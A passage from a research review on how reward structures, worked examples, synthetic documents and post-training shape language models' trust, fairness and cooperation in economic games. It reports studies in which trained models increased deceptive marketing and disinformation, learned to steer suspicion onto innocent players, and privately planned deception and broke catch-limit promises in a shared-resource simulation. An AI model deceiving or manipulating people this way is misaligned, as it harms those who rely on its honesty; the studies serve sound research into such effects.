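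The test results mainly reflect how well the models learned to play. Before training, GPT-3.5 reached a valid agreement with itself in only 6.8% of games. After training, it did so in 96.4% under individual reward and 91.0% under shared reward. Average scores with human partners also rose, from 0.8 to 4.9 for the individual-reward model and from 4.6 to 11.6 for the shared-reward model. The zero-sum model reached more agreements with itself but did not improve against GPT-4, and in preliminary tests it often failed to reach agreements with people.

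Liao and colleagues found that the trained models followed instructions better and invented fewer items, but did not seem to have learned negotiation tactics. Before training, the model failed to complete 93% of its games, so it also had no clear habit of sharing to compare with its later behaviour. The one obvious difference in manner was that dialogues grew longer under shared reward and shorter under individual reward. This fits the earlier finding by Cao and colleagues that shared reward makes exchanging information worthwhile.

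### Zero-sum and mixed self-play

Most recent work on zero-sum training has a different purpose. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used competition to improve reasoning. A single model played both sides of tic-tac-toe, a small poker game called Kuhn poker, and a simple negotiation. Even the negotiation ended in a win, a loss or a draw, so a trade that benefited both players equally earned neither of them any reward. The method keeps a separate average reward for each role, so that the advantage of moving first isn't counted as good play.

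Liu and colleagues tested the models on eight reasoning benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and science, and on seven games outside the training set. Training on the three games raised the average benchmark score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 34.0% to 44.5%. Imitating 25,000 expert games raised it only to 39.7%. These tests do not measure how a model divides money or repays trust.

But the results suggest a confound for such tests. Liu and colleagues found examples of habits carrying over from games to mathematics, including calculating expected values. A model that has improved at this may calculate that a selfish responder should accept any offer, and so offer less in an ultimatum game. The lower offer could then reflect better arithmetic rather than spite. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would need to compare the model with a copy that had gained as much reasoning ability without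 playing against anyone.

*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach by having a language model write new zero-sum games. It started from the three games in SPIRAL, added 26 more, and expanded the collection into 336 variants, some with different rules or board sizes and others with only a different notation. Training Qwen3-4B-Base on games that a larger model had played against itself raised the smaller model's average on 13 reasoning benchmarks from 45.5% to 62.5%. Reinforcement learning in self-play then added 2.4 percentage points.

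Most of that improvement came from imitation, so the final model does not isolate the effect of zero-sum reward. None of the benchmarks tests fairness or trust. The game generator could still help researchers study them, because variants that differ only in notation would show whether a social habit depends on how a game is written. But the generator's fixed code currently makes every game zero-sum.

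*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B on two competitive games, tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, and on a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which both players received the same reward for each card played correctly. It trained a specialist on each game and a generalist on all three, then tested them on harder related games: Connect Four, Leduc hold'em and a larger version of Hanabi. The generalist improved by 28.7% in Leduc hold'em and 22.9% in the larger Hanabi.

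They also placed the models in groups that answered mathematics and science questions. Specialists trained on competitive games did best when the group debated, and the Hanabi specialist did best when the group worked together. This could mean that competitive or cooperative habits carry over from games to other tasks. However, the specialists' training differed in the games used as well as the reward structure, and Hanabi requires skills that tic-tac-toe does not, such as inferring what a partner knows. The tic-tac-toe specialist also improved at the small version of Hanabi, so at least some of what it learned was unrelated to competition. The scores measure correct answers, not generosity, and a model can work very well with a partner without being generous.

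### Competing for an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulated competitors trying to win over an audience with sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. A model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news story, and twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. The model then trained on the message that the majority preferred. In a second version, it also learned to predict what the audience had thought of both messages.

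One message wins only if the other loses, so the contest between the writers is close to zero-sum. As in the negotiation experiment by Liao and colleagues, the models learn by imitating winners. El and Zou trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, tested them on new products, candidates and stories, and used GPT-4o to check the messages for false or harmful content.

The percentages of messages with each problem were:

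| Problem | Model | Before training | Winners only | Winners and audience's thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

Qwen's social media disinformation had the largest relative increase, 188.6%. It rose from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, or from about 17 to 49 in a set of 1,024. Llama's disinformation in the same task fell by 28.9%, even though its posts also became more popular with the audience. In these experiments, competing for an audience often increased deception, but not always.

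El and Zou's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but in their tables these figures come from Llama models trained in different ways. The model that gained 6.3 percentage points against the untrained one showed a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation. The model with the 14.0% rise gained 5.9 points, and its misrepresentation rate went from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches in 1,024.

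El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones and with each other, but not with a model trained without competition. A model trained on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the deception came from competition and how much from further training of any kind. The victims also differ from those in a trust game, because the models deceived the audience rather than their competitor. An audience that buys because of a sales pitch is somewhat like an investor, but the experiments do not test whether a model trained to win customers would keep money that a stranger entrusted to it.

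### Moral rewards and distant tests

A designer can also reward moral conduct directly. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), Tennant and colleagues trained language models on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with rewards based on two ethical theories. Their utilitarian reward depends on a move's consequences, which makes it similar to shared reward. Their deontological reward depends on the action itself, so it can, for example, penalise a player for betraying a partner who has cooperated, however much the betrayal earns.

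The researchers then tested the models on other matrix games, whose payoffs fit in a small table, and found that some of the moral behaviour carried over. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games were too similar, and the training too long, to show that the model had generalised. The objection seems fair if the claim is that the models learned a general moral disposition. Matrix games can have different payoffs but the same format and choices, so a model could respond to them in much the same way. A dictator game described in ordinary words would be a much harder test.

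*Pedagogical Games* reports that a language model trained with moral rewards on purely numerical games took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in interactive environments with unrelated content. The training games contained no moral language, so the model is less likely to have simply learned to repeat moral phrases.

This happened only when the model trained on repeated public goods games, in which several players contribute to a common pot that benefits everyone. Training on two-player games of reciprocity did not generalise. One possible reason is that the simple rule of responding in kind works well with one partner, while a contributor to a common pot can't aim its response at a single player. The difficulty of the environment also had to suit the model's ability. A repeated trust game is a two-player game of reciprocity, so if the result holds for other forms of training, a model that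 learns to repay in a trust game may become a reliable trustee without becoming kinder elsewhere. The reduction in harmful actions is still good evidence that rewards in games can affect behaviour outside them.

All of these models learned from rewards. Lu, Chen and Hansen, in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), instead trained GPT-4o on worked examples of the choices a selfish or a moral player would make.

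### Reading and steering other players

Whether an agent benefits from trusting others depends partly on how well it judges who deserves trust. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained models on games such as Werewolf and Avalon, where players with hidden roles talk, vote and try to expose or protect each other. Teammates win or lose together, and the reward is zero-sum between teams.

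When the only reward was for winning, learning was unreliable. In Werewolf, the average reward reached about 0.88 during training but ended at 0.38. So many things affect who wins, including what the other players say and how they vote, that the model cannot infer from the final result which of its statements helped. The Assassin in Avalon, who can win at the end by identifying one particular opponent, was an exception. The trained model learned to say little and concentrate on that choice.

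Rewards for specific skills worked better. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters improved from about 55% to 78% at inferring each Avalon player's team. In One Night Werewolf, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues trained models to play the Minion, who knows who the werewolf is and tries to direct suspicion elsewhere. The strongest, DeepSeek-7B, raised its chosen target's share of the other players' votes by 28.7 percentage points.

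Being able to tell who is lying could help an agent decide whom to trust with its money. The ability to direct suspicion towards an innocent player could also help it talk an investor into sending money that the agent doesn't plan to return. The experiments measure how accurately models judge other players, how much they sway votes, how often they win and how people rate them. They don't test what a model would do with money a stranger had entrusted to it.

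### The experiment that is still missing

Literature searches up to October 2026 found no study that trains a language model by reinforcement learning under several reward structures and then tests it on held-out ultimatum or trust games. Each existing study lacks a different part of that experiment.

| Study | Rewards used in training | Main missing part |
|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Shared, individual and zero-sum | Tests outside the training game |
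| Piche and colleagues | Shared and individual | Zero-sum reward and held-out games |
| Yuan and colleagues | Shared and zero-sum | The same training game for both, and tests of sharing |
| Liu and colleagues | Zero-sum | Other reward structures and tests of sharing |
| Li and colleagues | Zero-sum | Other reward structures and tests of sharing |
| El and Zou | Competition for an audience | A non-competitive comparison and money games |
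| *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* | Moral rewards and the game's own payoffs | Zero-sum reward and tests on trust or ultimatum games |
| Zhang, Zhai and colleagues | Team results and specific social skills | Separate reward structures and money games |

Adding zero-sum reward to the experiments by Piche and colleagues would take only a small change, but self-play would make the comparison with individual reward uninformative. Under zero-sum reward, a player in Trust-and-Split should claim everything, as agents trained under individual reward already do. The two groups would have almost the same experience in training, so similar play in a later ultimatum game would be weak evidence about whether reward structure matters.

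Training with fixed partners would solve this. Every agent could train half the time with a greedy partner and half with a reciprocating one, such as an Advantage Alignment agent. Under shared reward, the agent should leave coins to whichever partner values them more. Under individual reward, it should cooperate with the reciprocating partner and claim everything from the greedy one. Under zero-sum reward, it should claim everything from both. Agents would then learn visibly different behaviour under each reward structure with the same partners, and the held-out games could test whether any of that behaviour lasted.

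This experiment would not require a large laboratory. Piche and colleagues report that training one agent against a fixed Advantage Alignment partner takes about 12 hours on a single H100, a processor widely used for AI. At that rate, eight runs under each of the three reward structures and eight control runs on arithmetic would take 384 hours, or 16 days on one processor.

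## Language models trained on examples and descriptions of social behaviour

Researchers can change how a language model treats other players without rewarding it. They can train it to imitate worked examples of selfish or moral choices, or to predict text that describes people as kind or exploitative. If such training also changes how the model divides money and how much it trusts strangers, reward structure is at most one of several causes.

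### Worked examples of selfish and moral choices

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* computed the best choices for a selfish player and for a moral one, then trained two copies of GPT-4o to imitate them. The selfish player maximises its own expected money. The moral player follows a version of Kant's rule that you should act as you would want everyone to act. Half of its utility is its own expected money, and the other half is what it would earn if the other player used the same strategy.

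All the examples came from a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's choice before making its own. Suppose each player gets 75 if both cooperate and 30 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 90 and leaves the other with 10. A player is equally likely to move first or second. Against opponents who cooperate as often as people do, a player earns 43.2 on average by always defecting and 36.5 by cooperating unless the other has defected, so the selfish player defects. The moral player also considers what it would earn if both players used the same strategy, which is 30 for constant defection and 75 for conditional cooperation. It averages the two amounts for each strategy, getting 36.6 for defection and 55.8 for conditional cooperation, so it cooperates.

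Each copy learned from only 400 examples that included written-out reasoning. The researchers tested both copies in 50 sessions with six sets of payoffs for each game, including two games not used in training. In their trust game, the trustee either returns a fixed amount or keeps everything. In their ultimatum game, the proposer offers either an equal split of 100 points or one fixed unequal split, and if the responder refuses, each player gets 10 points. The human figures come from an earlier experiment with 112 people.

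| Choice (% of the time) | Humans | GPT-4o | Selfish copy | Moral copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperates first | 30 | 97 | 100 | 98 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: answers cooperation with cooperation | 31 | 98 | 0 | 89 |
| Trust game: invests | 44 | 97 | 100 | 99 |
| Trust game: repays | 33 | 95 | 55 | 88 |
| Ultimatum game: offers an equal split | 51 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Ultimatum game: accepts an unequal split | 91 | 92 | 56 | 49 |

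The gap between the two copies was 89 percentage points for the second player in the training game and 33 points for the trustee. In the ultimatum game, the gap was zero for offers and 7 points for acceptances.

A trustee that maximises its own payoff never repays in a single round, but even the selfish copy repaid 55% of the time. It also repaid more often when keeping the money was worth 90 points (66% to 82% of the time) than when it was worth 80 (24% to 40%). The training had made it less generous than GPT-4o but had not taught it to maximise its own payoff in a new game.

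### Why the selfish copy offers equal splits

The researchers also asked the models how often they expected other players to accept an unequal offer. For a split of 60 to 40, the selfish copy answered 50% on average. At that rate, the unequal offer is worth 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 10 = 35 points to the proposer, while the equal one is worth 50. The same calculation favours the equal split for all six sets of payoffs. The copy's offers therefore fit a player who cares only about money and fears refusal. Theory predicts this ambiguity, because a proposer may offer an equal split out of either fairness or self-interest.

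The selfish copy's forecast was badly wrong, as 96% of people accepted 40 points out of 100. At that rate, the unequal offer earns the proposer an average of 58 points. If the selfish copy chooses by expected payoff, correcting its forecast would make it less generous without changing its preferences.

The selfish copy's refusals are harder to explain, because a selfish responder should take any offer above the 10 points it gets by refusing. The copy always accepted offers of 40 or 35 points, but it accepted 25 only 24% of the time and never accepted 15, which 81% of people accepted. The moral copy accepted 15 only 2% of the time, although according to the paper a Kantian player accepts any offer. Both copies refused much more than GPT-4o did, so the cause is probably something they shared in training, such as the format of the examples or the practice in comparing payoffs.

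Training on the examples changed GPT-4o's behaviour in a way that instructions alone did not, as the model cooperated at high rates whether it was simply told to be selfish or to be moral. The trained copies also differed outside the games. In a simulated market with two sellers and prompts that stressed competition, the selfish copy set prices at the level economic theory predicts for self-interested sellers, and the moral copy set them well below that level.

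### Documents about the people who use AI

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) had a language model write news articles, research papers, policy briefs and forum threads about how people use AI assistants, then trained copies of Qwen3-32B to predict the text. The training material contained no games. Its four sets of documents were all based on the same 1,625 scenarios but gave the users different motives.

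In one scenario, researchers ask an AI assistant to survey a field. In the prosocial set, they do this to make findings available to the public. In the self-advancing set, they want to further their careers, and in the task-focused set, they just want to finish the review. In the antisocial set, they leave out contrary evidence and mislead funders. Each set had 12,358 training documents, or about 11 million words. Kumar and colleagues trained three copies of the model on each set.

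The copies learned the claims in the documents. Antisocial models endorsed the claim that users mainly exploit others 98% of the time, compared with 7% for the original model. They also attributed bad intent to 78% of harmless requests, while no other model did so for more than 2%.

In the trust game, each model had $10 and could send any whole number of dollars to a person, an AI-assistant user or an AI agent. The recipient received three times the amount sent. In a separate prompt, each model estimated how much it would get back if it sent the full $10. The models never played the recipient, so the game measures their trust but not whether they would return money.

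Prosocial models sent more than antisocial ones when they had no information about the partner's past. In one version of the test, the prosocial models sent $5.50, the antisocial models $4.10 and the original model $3.50. Training on documents about exploitative users apparently made the model more trusting.

Training on documents about AI may raise transfers whatever the documents say about users. In a second version of the test, the original model sent $1.54 to an unfamiliar person, while the antisocial models sent $3.47 and models trained on discussions of misbehaving AI systems sent $2.90. But in the first version, models trained on stories of good or bad luck sent no more than the original. The fairer comparison is therefore between the prosocial and antisocial models, because their documents differ only in the users' motives.

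The models' forecasts do not fit their choices well, so they are weak evidence that the antisocial models sent less because they expected less back. The original model expected a person to return $11.30 if it sent $10. A selfish investor with that forecast would have sent everything, but the model sent $1.54. The antisocial models expected $9.73 back, which would have led a selfish investor to send nothing, but they sent $3.47.

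Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with OLMo-3.1-32B, a model from a different family. The prosocial version sent $3.40 to a stranger, the original $2.30 and the antisocial version $1.10. This time the antisocial documents reduced trust below its starting level. But the antisocial version predicted a slightly higher return than the prosocial one ($13.20 against $12.60), so the results support the effect on transfers better than they support the explanation based on expected returns.

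### When the partner has a record

The researchers then showed the Qwen models ten earlier exchanges between the partner and other people. In some tests a random device decided how much to return, although the rest of the money still went to the other player. The average amounts sent, in dollars, were:

| Record of ten exchanges | Original | Prosocial | Antisocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who returned a lot | 6.2 | 8.6 | 7.3 |
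| AI-assistant user who returned a lot | 6.0 | 8.6 | 3.7 |
| Person who returned little | 3.9 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| Device that returned a lot | 5.1 | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| Device that returned little | 3.6 | 5.4 | 7.2 |

Even when a person had a good record, the prosocial models sent them $1.30 more than the antisocial models did. The gap was $4.90 when the person was an AI-assistant user, the kind of person the documents were about. The antisocial models expected that user to return about $15 out of $30, similar to what the prosocial models expected, but sent less than half as much as the prosocial models did.

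When a person had returned little, the antisocial models protected their money, while the prosocial models sent $4.30, which was generous but poor judgement. Oddly, both kinds of model had sent nothing after seeing only three bad exchanges, so more evidence of exploitation made the prosocial models more willing to send money. The original model was also inconsistent, since it sent more to a known exploiter than to a stranger.

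The antisocial models sent $7.20 when a device with the same poor record made the decision. Fear of losing money can't explain their distrust, because the device was just as likely to lose it. The distrust seems to be aimed at people. The antisocial OLMo models showed a weaker version of this pattern, sending $3.50 to the device and $1.50 to the person, but the prosocial OLMo models sent the device $6.50.

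### Gifts and promises

Distrust did not go together with meanness in a dictator game where the gift triples. The original model gave nothing, while the antisocial models gave a person $3.02 on average and an AI-assistant user $0.87, with large differences between copies. The standard error for the $0.87 is as large as the average, which with three copies means that one gave about $2.60 and the other two gave nothing.

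Kumar and colleagues also rewrote the antisocial documents to leave out descriptions of how AI assistants behave, in case the models were imitating badly behaved assistants. Models trained on the new set still described users as exploitative, but they gave a person $9.39 out of $10.

A fishing simulation is closer to a test of trustworthiness, because the agents can make promises and break them. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish, and the remaining fish double each month. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the stock never falls. Five original models kept the fish stock from collapsing for the full 12 months in all five runs. When an antisocial model replaced one of them, the stock collapsed early in all 15 runs. The antisocial model caught 23.3 tons on average in the first month, and in every run it privately planned to mislead the others. After it promised to limit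 its catch, its next catch exceeded that limit 82% of the time.

The prosocial documents had no matching benefit. Groups of five prosocial models lasted the year in only 6 of 15 runs, fewer than the original model. Training on the documents had also made the models worse at answering in the required format, and brief reinforcement learning on using software tools only partly fixed this. Some of the prosocial groups' failures may therefore be due to incompetence, though that would not explain the antisocial model's planned deceptions.

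The antisocial documents changed the model's character as well as its opinion of its users. On a questionnaire about hypothetical situations, its share of manipulative choices rose from 22% to 96%. This change of character could in principle explain its low transfers. To test a related idea, the researchers limited how far the models' internal activity could drift from that of the usual assistant persona. The prosocial models' transfers went from $5.78 to $5.55 and the antisocial models' from $4.01 to $3.29. The gap remained, so that drift, at least, does not account for it.

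### Learning another model's arguments

Cooperation can also spread to models that nobody has retrained. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which two teams of five discuss and vote on whether to cooperate. Each team gains 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect, and a team that defects alone takes 6 points from the other. The larger model Kimi-K2 played 10,000 games with instructions to cooperate and to persuade its teammates. The researchers discarded its arguments that relied on retaliation and trained Qwen3-14B to imitate those that defended cooperation on principle.

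Placing one trained agent, called a seed, among four ordinary Qwen3-14B agents raised cooperation in unfamiliar scenarios from 24.8% to 62.2%. When the seed could announce its vote but not argue for it, cooperation was 38%. About two thirds of the gain therefore came from the seed's arguments. Its teammates had the same weights and payoffs as before.

Hsing and colleagues then put trained agents in a survival simulation where 100 agents trade sugar and spice in pairs. An agent can agree to a trade and then keep its goods, so each has to trust the other, much as an investor does. One population contained only trained agents and the other only untrained ones, and both were instructed to exploit others. The trained agents completed a trade in 91.5% of their encounters, compared with 21.6% for the untrained agents.

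This transfer from one game to another is impressive, but completing a trade also takes skill in negotiating and a correctly formatted offer. The researchers also cite a change in the agents' recorded moral leaning as evidence of a disposition, but a shift of only 0.046 on a scale from −1 to 1 is weak support. Because the researchers discarded retaliatory arguments, the trained agents may be as easy to exploit as the shared-reward agents of Piche and colleagues.

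### Pessimism from lessons in the prompt

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, changed the behaviour of language models without changing their weights. Groups of four models played two short Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which defection is the equilibrium, then a three-round public goods game, and finally a ten-round public goods game in which players could pay to punish each other. After each stage, Claude Opus 4.1 read the record and wrote strategic lessons, which the researchers added to the prompts for the next stage.

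Agents in these groups earned 153.6 tokens on average in the last game, 27.4% less than the 211.7 earned by agents that played only that game. When the researchers replaced the lessons with bland advice, such as to think carefully, agents that went through the same games earned 251.1. The harm therefore came from the lessons, not the sequence of games. The agents' written reasoning supports this conclusion. Madmoun and Lahlou found what they call learned pessimism, an assumption that others would defect in the current game because defection had paid off in earlier ones, in 62% of the reasoning records with the strategic lessons and fewer than 5% with the bland advice.

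The study lists cooperation as 0% with both kinds of lesson. Earnings are a loose measure of cooperation in this game, because players also lose tokens through punishment. In a separate test, letting players send messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered average earnings from 184.4 to 127.5. The drop in earnings with the lessons is therefore good evidence that they made the agents play worse, but weaker evidence that they made the agents less cooperative. The lessons did not change the model's weights, so their effect would not carry over to a new prompt without them.

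### How the effects compare with those of game rewards

In the game used for training, examples can change behaviour about as much as rewards can. The selfish copy of GPT-4o never returned cooperation, while the moral copy did so 89% of the time. Piche and colleagues found a similarly wide gap between agents trained with individual reward and those trained with shared reward. The models and games differ too much for a closer comparison.

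Results outside the training game are hard to compare with those from reinforcement learning, because the reinforcement learning studies have no corresponding figures for held-out money games. Worked examples produced a 33-point gap in repayment in the trust game. Documents produced a gap in the money sent to an unknown partner of $1.40 for Qwen and $2.30 for OLMo, or 14% and 23% of the $10. The nearest reinforcement learning result, the drop in harmful actions in *Pedagogical Games*, can't be converted into dollars sent or returned.

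Changes that involve no training can have effects larger than any of these. A good record raised the original Qwen model's transfer to a person from $1.54 to $6.21. In a four-player Stag Hunt, Madmoun and Lahlou raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7% by letting each player send one word beforehand. A small difference in what the agents know or can say could easily mask a one- or two-dollar effect of the training reward.

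These studies show that a model's trust and generosity can change without any game reward. This makes experiments on reward structure harder to interpret, though it doesn't show that rewards have no effect. A language model that trains in a zero-sum negotiation also produces and learns from text about rivals, bluffs and betrayal, and a small amount of such text may be enough to affect it. When Kumar and colleagues added about 130 antisocial documents to ordinary web text, making up 1% of the training material, agreement with the antisocial claims was 64%, compared with 13% for web text alone. The effect on behaviour was less consistent. Models trained on the 1% mixture sent a stranger $4.38, while those trained only on antisocial documents sent $3.51.

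An experimenter could separate the influence of the text from that of the reward by training a second copy of the model to predict the same transcripts as plain text, without any reward. If this copy and the rewarded one then played held-out games in the same way, the text alone would be enough to explain the change. The reward structure would still be an indirect cause, because it led the agents to write those transcripts, but a developer could prevent the effect by filtering the text without changing the reward.

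## Comparisons of released models before and after post-training

Some developers publish versions of a language model from several points in its training, including the finished one. Researchers can have each version play the same games and see when the behaviour changes. Because the researchers do not choose the training data or the rewards, these comparisons are weaker evidence of cause than an experiment. But they cover many more models and show the effects of ordinary post-training, which nearly every model in use has been through.

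### Seven families at three stages

In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of each model in seven open-weight families, with sizes from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The first version had only learned to predict text, the second had also learned to imitate example answers, and the third had gone through a further stage of training that differed between families. Four families used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Two used reinforcement learning from human preferences, and DeepSeekMath, a model for mathematics, used GRPO.

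Copies of the same model played each other for 200 rounds and could see either the last two rounds or the last forty. The prompt gave a 99% chance of another round. With forty rounds visible, the average cooperation rates across the seven families were:

| What counts as cooperating (% of the time) | Pretrained | After imitation | After preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods: contributes to a shared pot | 58 | 38 | 37 |
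| Common resource: takes the smaller amount | 65 | 31 | 23 |
| Donation: pays to give money to two others | 54 | 14 | 10 |
| Volunteer's dilemma: pays so that everyone benefits | 76 | 47 | 40 |
| Assurance: joins a project that needs enough members | 87 | 76 | 78 |

In the Traveller's Dilemma, the post-trained models looked more cooperative than the pretrained ones. Two players each claim an amount, and both receive the lower of the two claims, but the lower claimant also gets a bonus and the higher claimant loses a penalty. Both do well if both claim a lot, but each gains by slightly undercutting the other. On a scale from 0 for the lowest possible claim to 100 for the highest, the average claim was about 40 for the pretrained models, 67 after imitation and 62 at the final stage.

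The trust game had one investor and two trustees. In one version, the investor could keep 10 or invest it. Investing gave each trustee 15, and each trustee chose to return either 7 or nothing, so the investor profited only if both repaid. All three chose at the same time, and the trustees' choices took effect only if the investor invested.

Here too, the pretrained models cooperated most, and the two later stages differed by only 0.2 percentage points on average. Liu and colleagues report the trust game's rates only within averages over several games. For Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade, which started from a Qwen3 model, they give averages with and without the trust game, so we can calculate that the trust game's rate was about 97% for the pretrained model, 48% after imitation and 39% after training on human preferences.

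These figures combine trust with trustworthiness, because they count the investor and both trustees equally. The 39% could come from investors who always invested and trustees who repaid 9% of the time, or from investors who never invested and trustees who chose to repay 59% of the time.

### When models see more of the past

Models cooperated less when they could see forty past rounds instead of two. Averaged over the trust game and the five games in the table, the drop was 1.2 points for the pretrained models, 8.1 after imitation training and 10.9 at the final stage. Imitation training therefore accounts for about 70% of the increase. Reward can't explain that part, because imitation training uses no reward.

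The size of the increase is uncertain because there are only seven model families. Based on the published average and spread, the 95% interval for the increase after imitation is about 0.2 to 13.7 points. In InternLM2, the drop instead shrank from 7.6 points to 2.3. In OLMo 3, imitation produced a drop of 13.5 points, which preference training then reduced to 8.9.

A longer record could reduce cooperation through a feedback loop. If one copy withholds a contribution and the other then does the same, a forty-round window keeps those rounds visible to both for longer. Agents that seldom resume cooperating after a bad round would then keep withholding.

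Liu and colleagues also asked models for a single choice in the public goods game, with or without the record of an earlier game. Even when the prompt said this was the last round, showing the record lowered contributions by 16 points after imitation and 12 at the final stage, though the effect varied widely across model families. A player in the last round has no future income to protect, so the models seem to have been reacting to the earlier game.

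The researchers also gave the models invented records and varied only what the prompt said about future rounds. The prospect of further rounds raised final-stage models' restraint in the common-resource game by 25 points, so these models responded to the instruction. In the trust game, it made a difference of only 1.5 points. Unless changes in the two roles cancelled out, these models did not repay mainly to secure future investments.

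### Were the pretrained models cooperative?

In the donation game, an agent that puts a weight w on every other player's money should donate if w is greater than the cost divided by the total benefit to the others. This threshold ranges from 0.42 to 0.91 across the four payoff levels tested, so a moderately altruistic agent with w = 0.6 would donate at some levels and refuse at others. But the pretrained models' average donation rate stayed between 53% and 54% at all four, which looks more like random choice than a social preference.

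The results for each pretrained model, again with forty rounds visible, show that the average describes hardly any of them:

| Pretrained model | Public goods (%) | Donation (%) | Assurance (%) | Traveller's claim (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 4 |
| DeepSeekMath | 99 | 96 | 99 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 | 98 | 89 | 99 | 27 |
| Mistral | 48 | 48 | 73 | 32 |
| InternLM2 | 37 | 42 | 41 | 37 |
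| OLMo 3 | 10 | 2 | 96 | 86 |
| Qwen3 | 16 | 1 | 100 | 58 |

In most of the games, SmolLM2 behaves like an agent with fully shared reward, which should contribute regardless of the payoffs. But in the Traveller's Dilemma it claimed almost the minimum. An agent that cared about the two players' total would claim as much as possible there, because the bonus and penalty cancel out and the total is twice the lower claim. Always picking the first option would produce both results if the prompts listed the cooperative action and the lowest claim first. The paper does not mention shuffling the options, so this explanation remains possible.

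InternLM2 cooperated about 40% of the time in games with very different incentives, and changing the payoffs made almost no difference. Its choices were close to random. Mistral responded only slightly more to incentives, cooperating more in the assurance game than in the other games.

OLMo 3 and Qwen3 clearly responded to the incentives. They almost never donated, but they nearly always joined the assurance project, where joining is the better choice if the others join. As the cost of volunteering rose from one eighth to seven eighths of the benefit, OLMo 3's rate of volunteering fell from 83% to 30% and Qwen3's from 98% to 82%.

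These two families provide the best evidence on how post-training affects a model that can already follow the game, and the effects on cooperation were mixed. After imitation, the Qwen3 family's public goods contributions rose from 16% to 53%, while its rate in the trust game halved. OLMo 3's contributions fell from 10% to 7% after imitation, then rose to 13% after preference training. But in both families, seeing more history reduced cooperation more after imitation than before. The finding about memory is therefore more convincing than the claim that pretrained models are more cooperative.

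### Opposite effects of the last stage

On average, the final stage hardly changed public goods contributions, because very large changes in opposite directions largely offset each other. DeepSeekMath's contributions fell from 36% to 4%, while those of Zephyr, the post-trained version of Mistral, rose from 54% to 89%. Someone who tested only DeepSeekMath could easily conclude that reward makes models selfish.

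Nvidia released more stages than the other developers, so Liu and colleagues could follow Nemotron-Cascade through seven versions. The middle column averages the games in the first table, and the trust figures are again worked out from the published averages:

| Latest training stage | Average of five games (%) | Trust game (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 46 | 97 |
| Imitation | 45 | 48 |
| Human preferences | 39 | 39 |
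| Following instructions | 53 | 70 |
| Mathematics | 54 | 74 |
| Programming | 53 | 66 |
| Software repair | 52 | 66 |

The largest increase came from a stage that rewarded the model for obeying explicit constraints on its answers. The model's rate in the trust game rose by about 30 points, although the reward had nothing to do with sharing or trust. Its cooperation also became less sensitive to the payoffs, so the model may not have learned to value cooperation. Each stage comes from a single training run, and the five repetitions of each game do not show how much the results would vary between training runs.

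The human-preference stage lowered cooperation in repeated play but raised the five-game average from 40% to 56% when the model made a single choice with no history. The difference was similar in the public goods game, where final-stage models across the seven families contributed 8.6 points more than imitation-stage models in a single decision but 0.8 points less in repeated play. Preference training may therefore make a model look generous in a single decision without making it more cooperative in repeated play.

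### How stake and opponent change ultimatum offers

Araujo and Uhlig suspected that training for human approval produces very generous ultimatum offers, which are one-off choices of this kind. They did not test this, but they did vary the stake from $10 to $10,000 and the type of player. The table gives the average offer and the smallest share each model would accept, both as a percentage of the sum, and the change in the offer in percentage points:

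| Model | Average offer | Smallest share accepted | Change if the responder is a person | Change for each tenfold rise in the stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8 | 0.2 | +7 | 0 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 23 | 12 | −24 | +6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 33 | 16 | +27 | −5 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 44 | 10 | −2 | −9 |
| Mistral, 7B | 62 | 47 | +7 | −5 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 68 | 36 | +13 | −13 |

Four of the six models offered a smaller share as the stake grew. A fixed weight on the other player's money can't explain this, because the share offered would then be the same for $10 and $10,000. The linear version of inequity aversion also predicts a constant share. Offers above half are even harder to explain. A proposer would prefer them for their own sake only if it valued the other player's money more than its own, which none of the three reward structures trains it to do.

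Judging by their written reasons, the models may have been too cautious. Many of the generous answers describe refusal as the main danger and recommend conceding more to avoid it. Mistral, for example, advised a person playing against an AI to keep $1 and offer $9. Araujo and Uhlig acknowledge that such explanations may not describe how the model reached its answer.

GPT-5 mini came closest to the selfish prediction, but it did not always maximise its earnings. When it played for itself against a person, it offered about 18% of the $10. Most people refuse offers that low, so a proposer who cared only about money would have offered more.

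### Expectations about repayment

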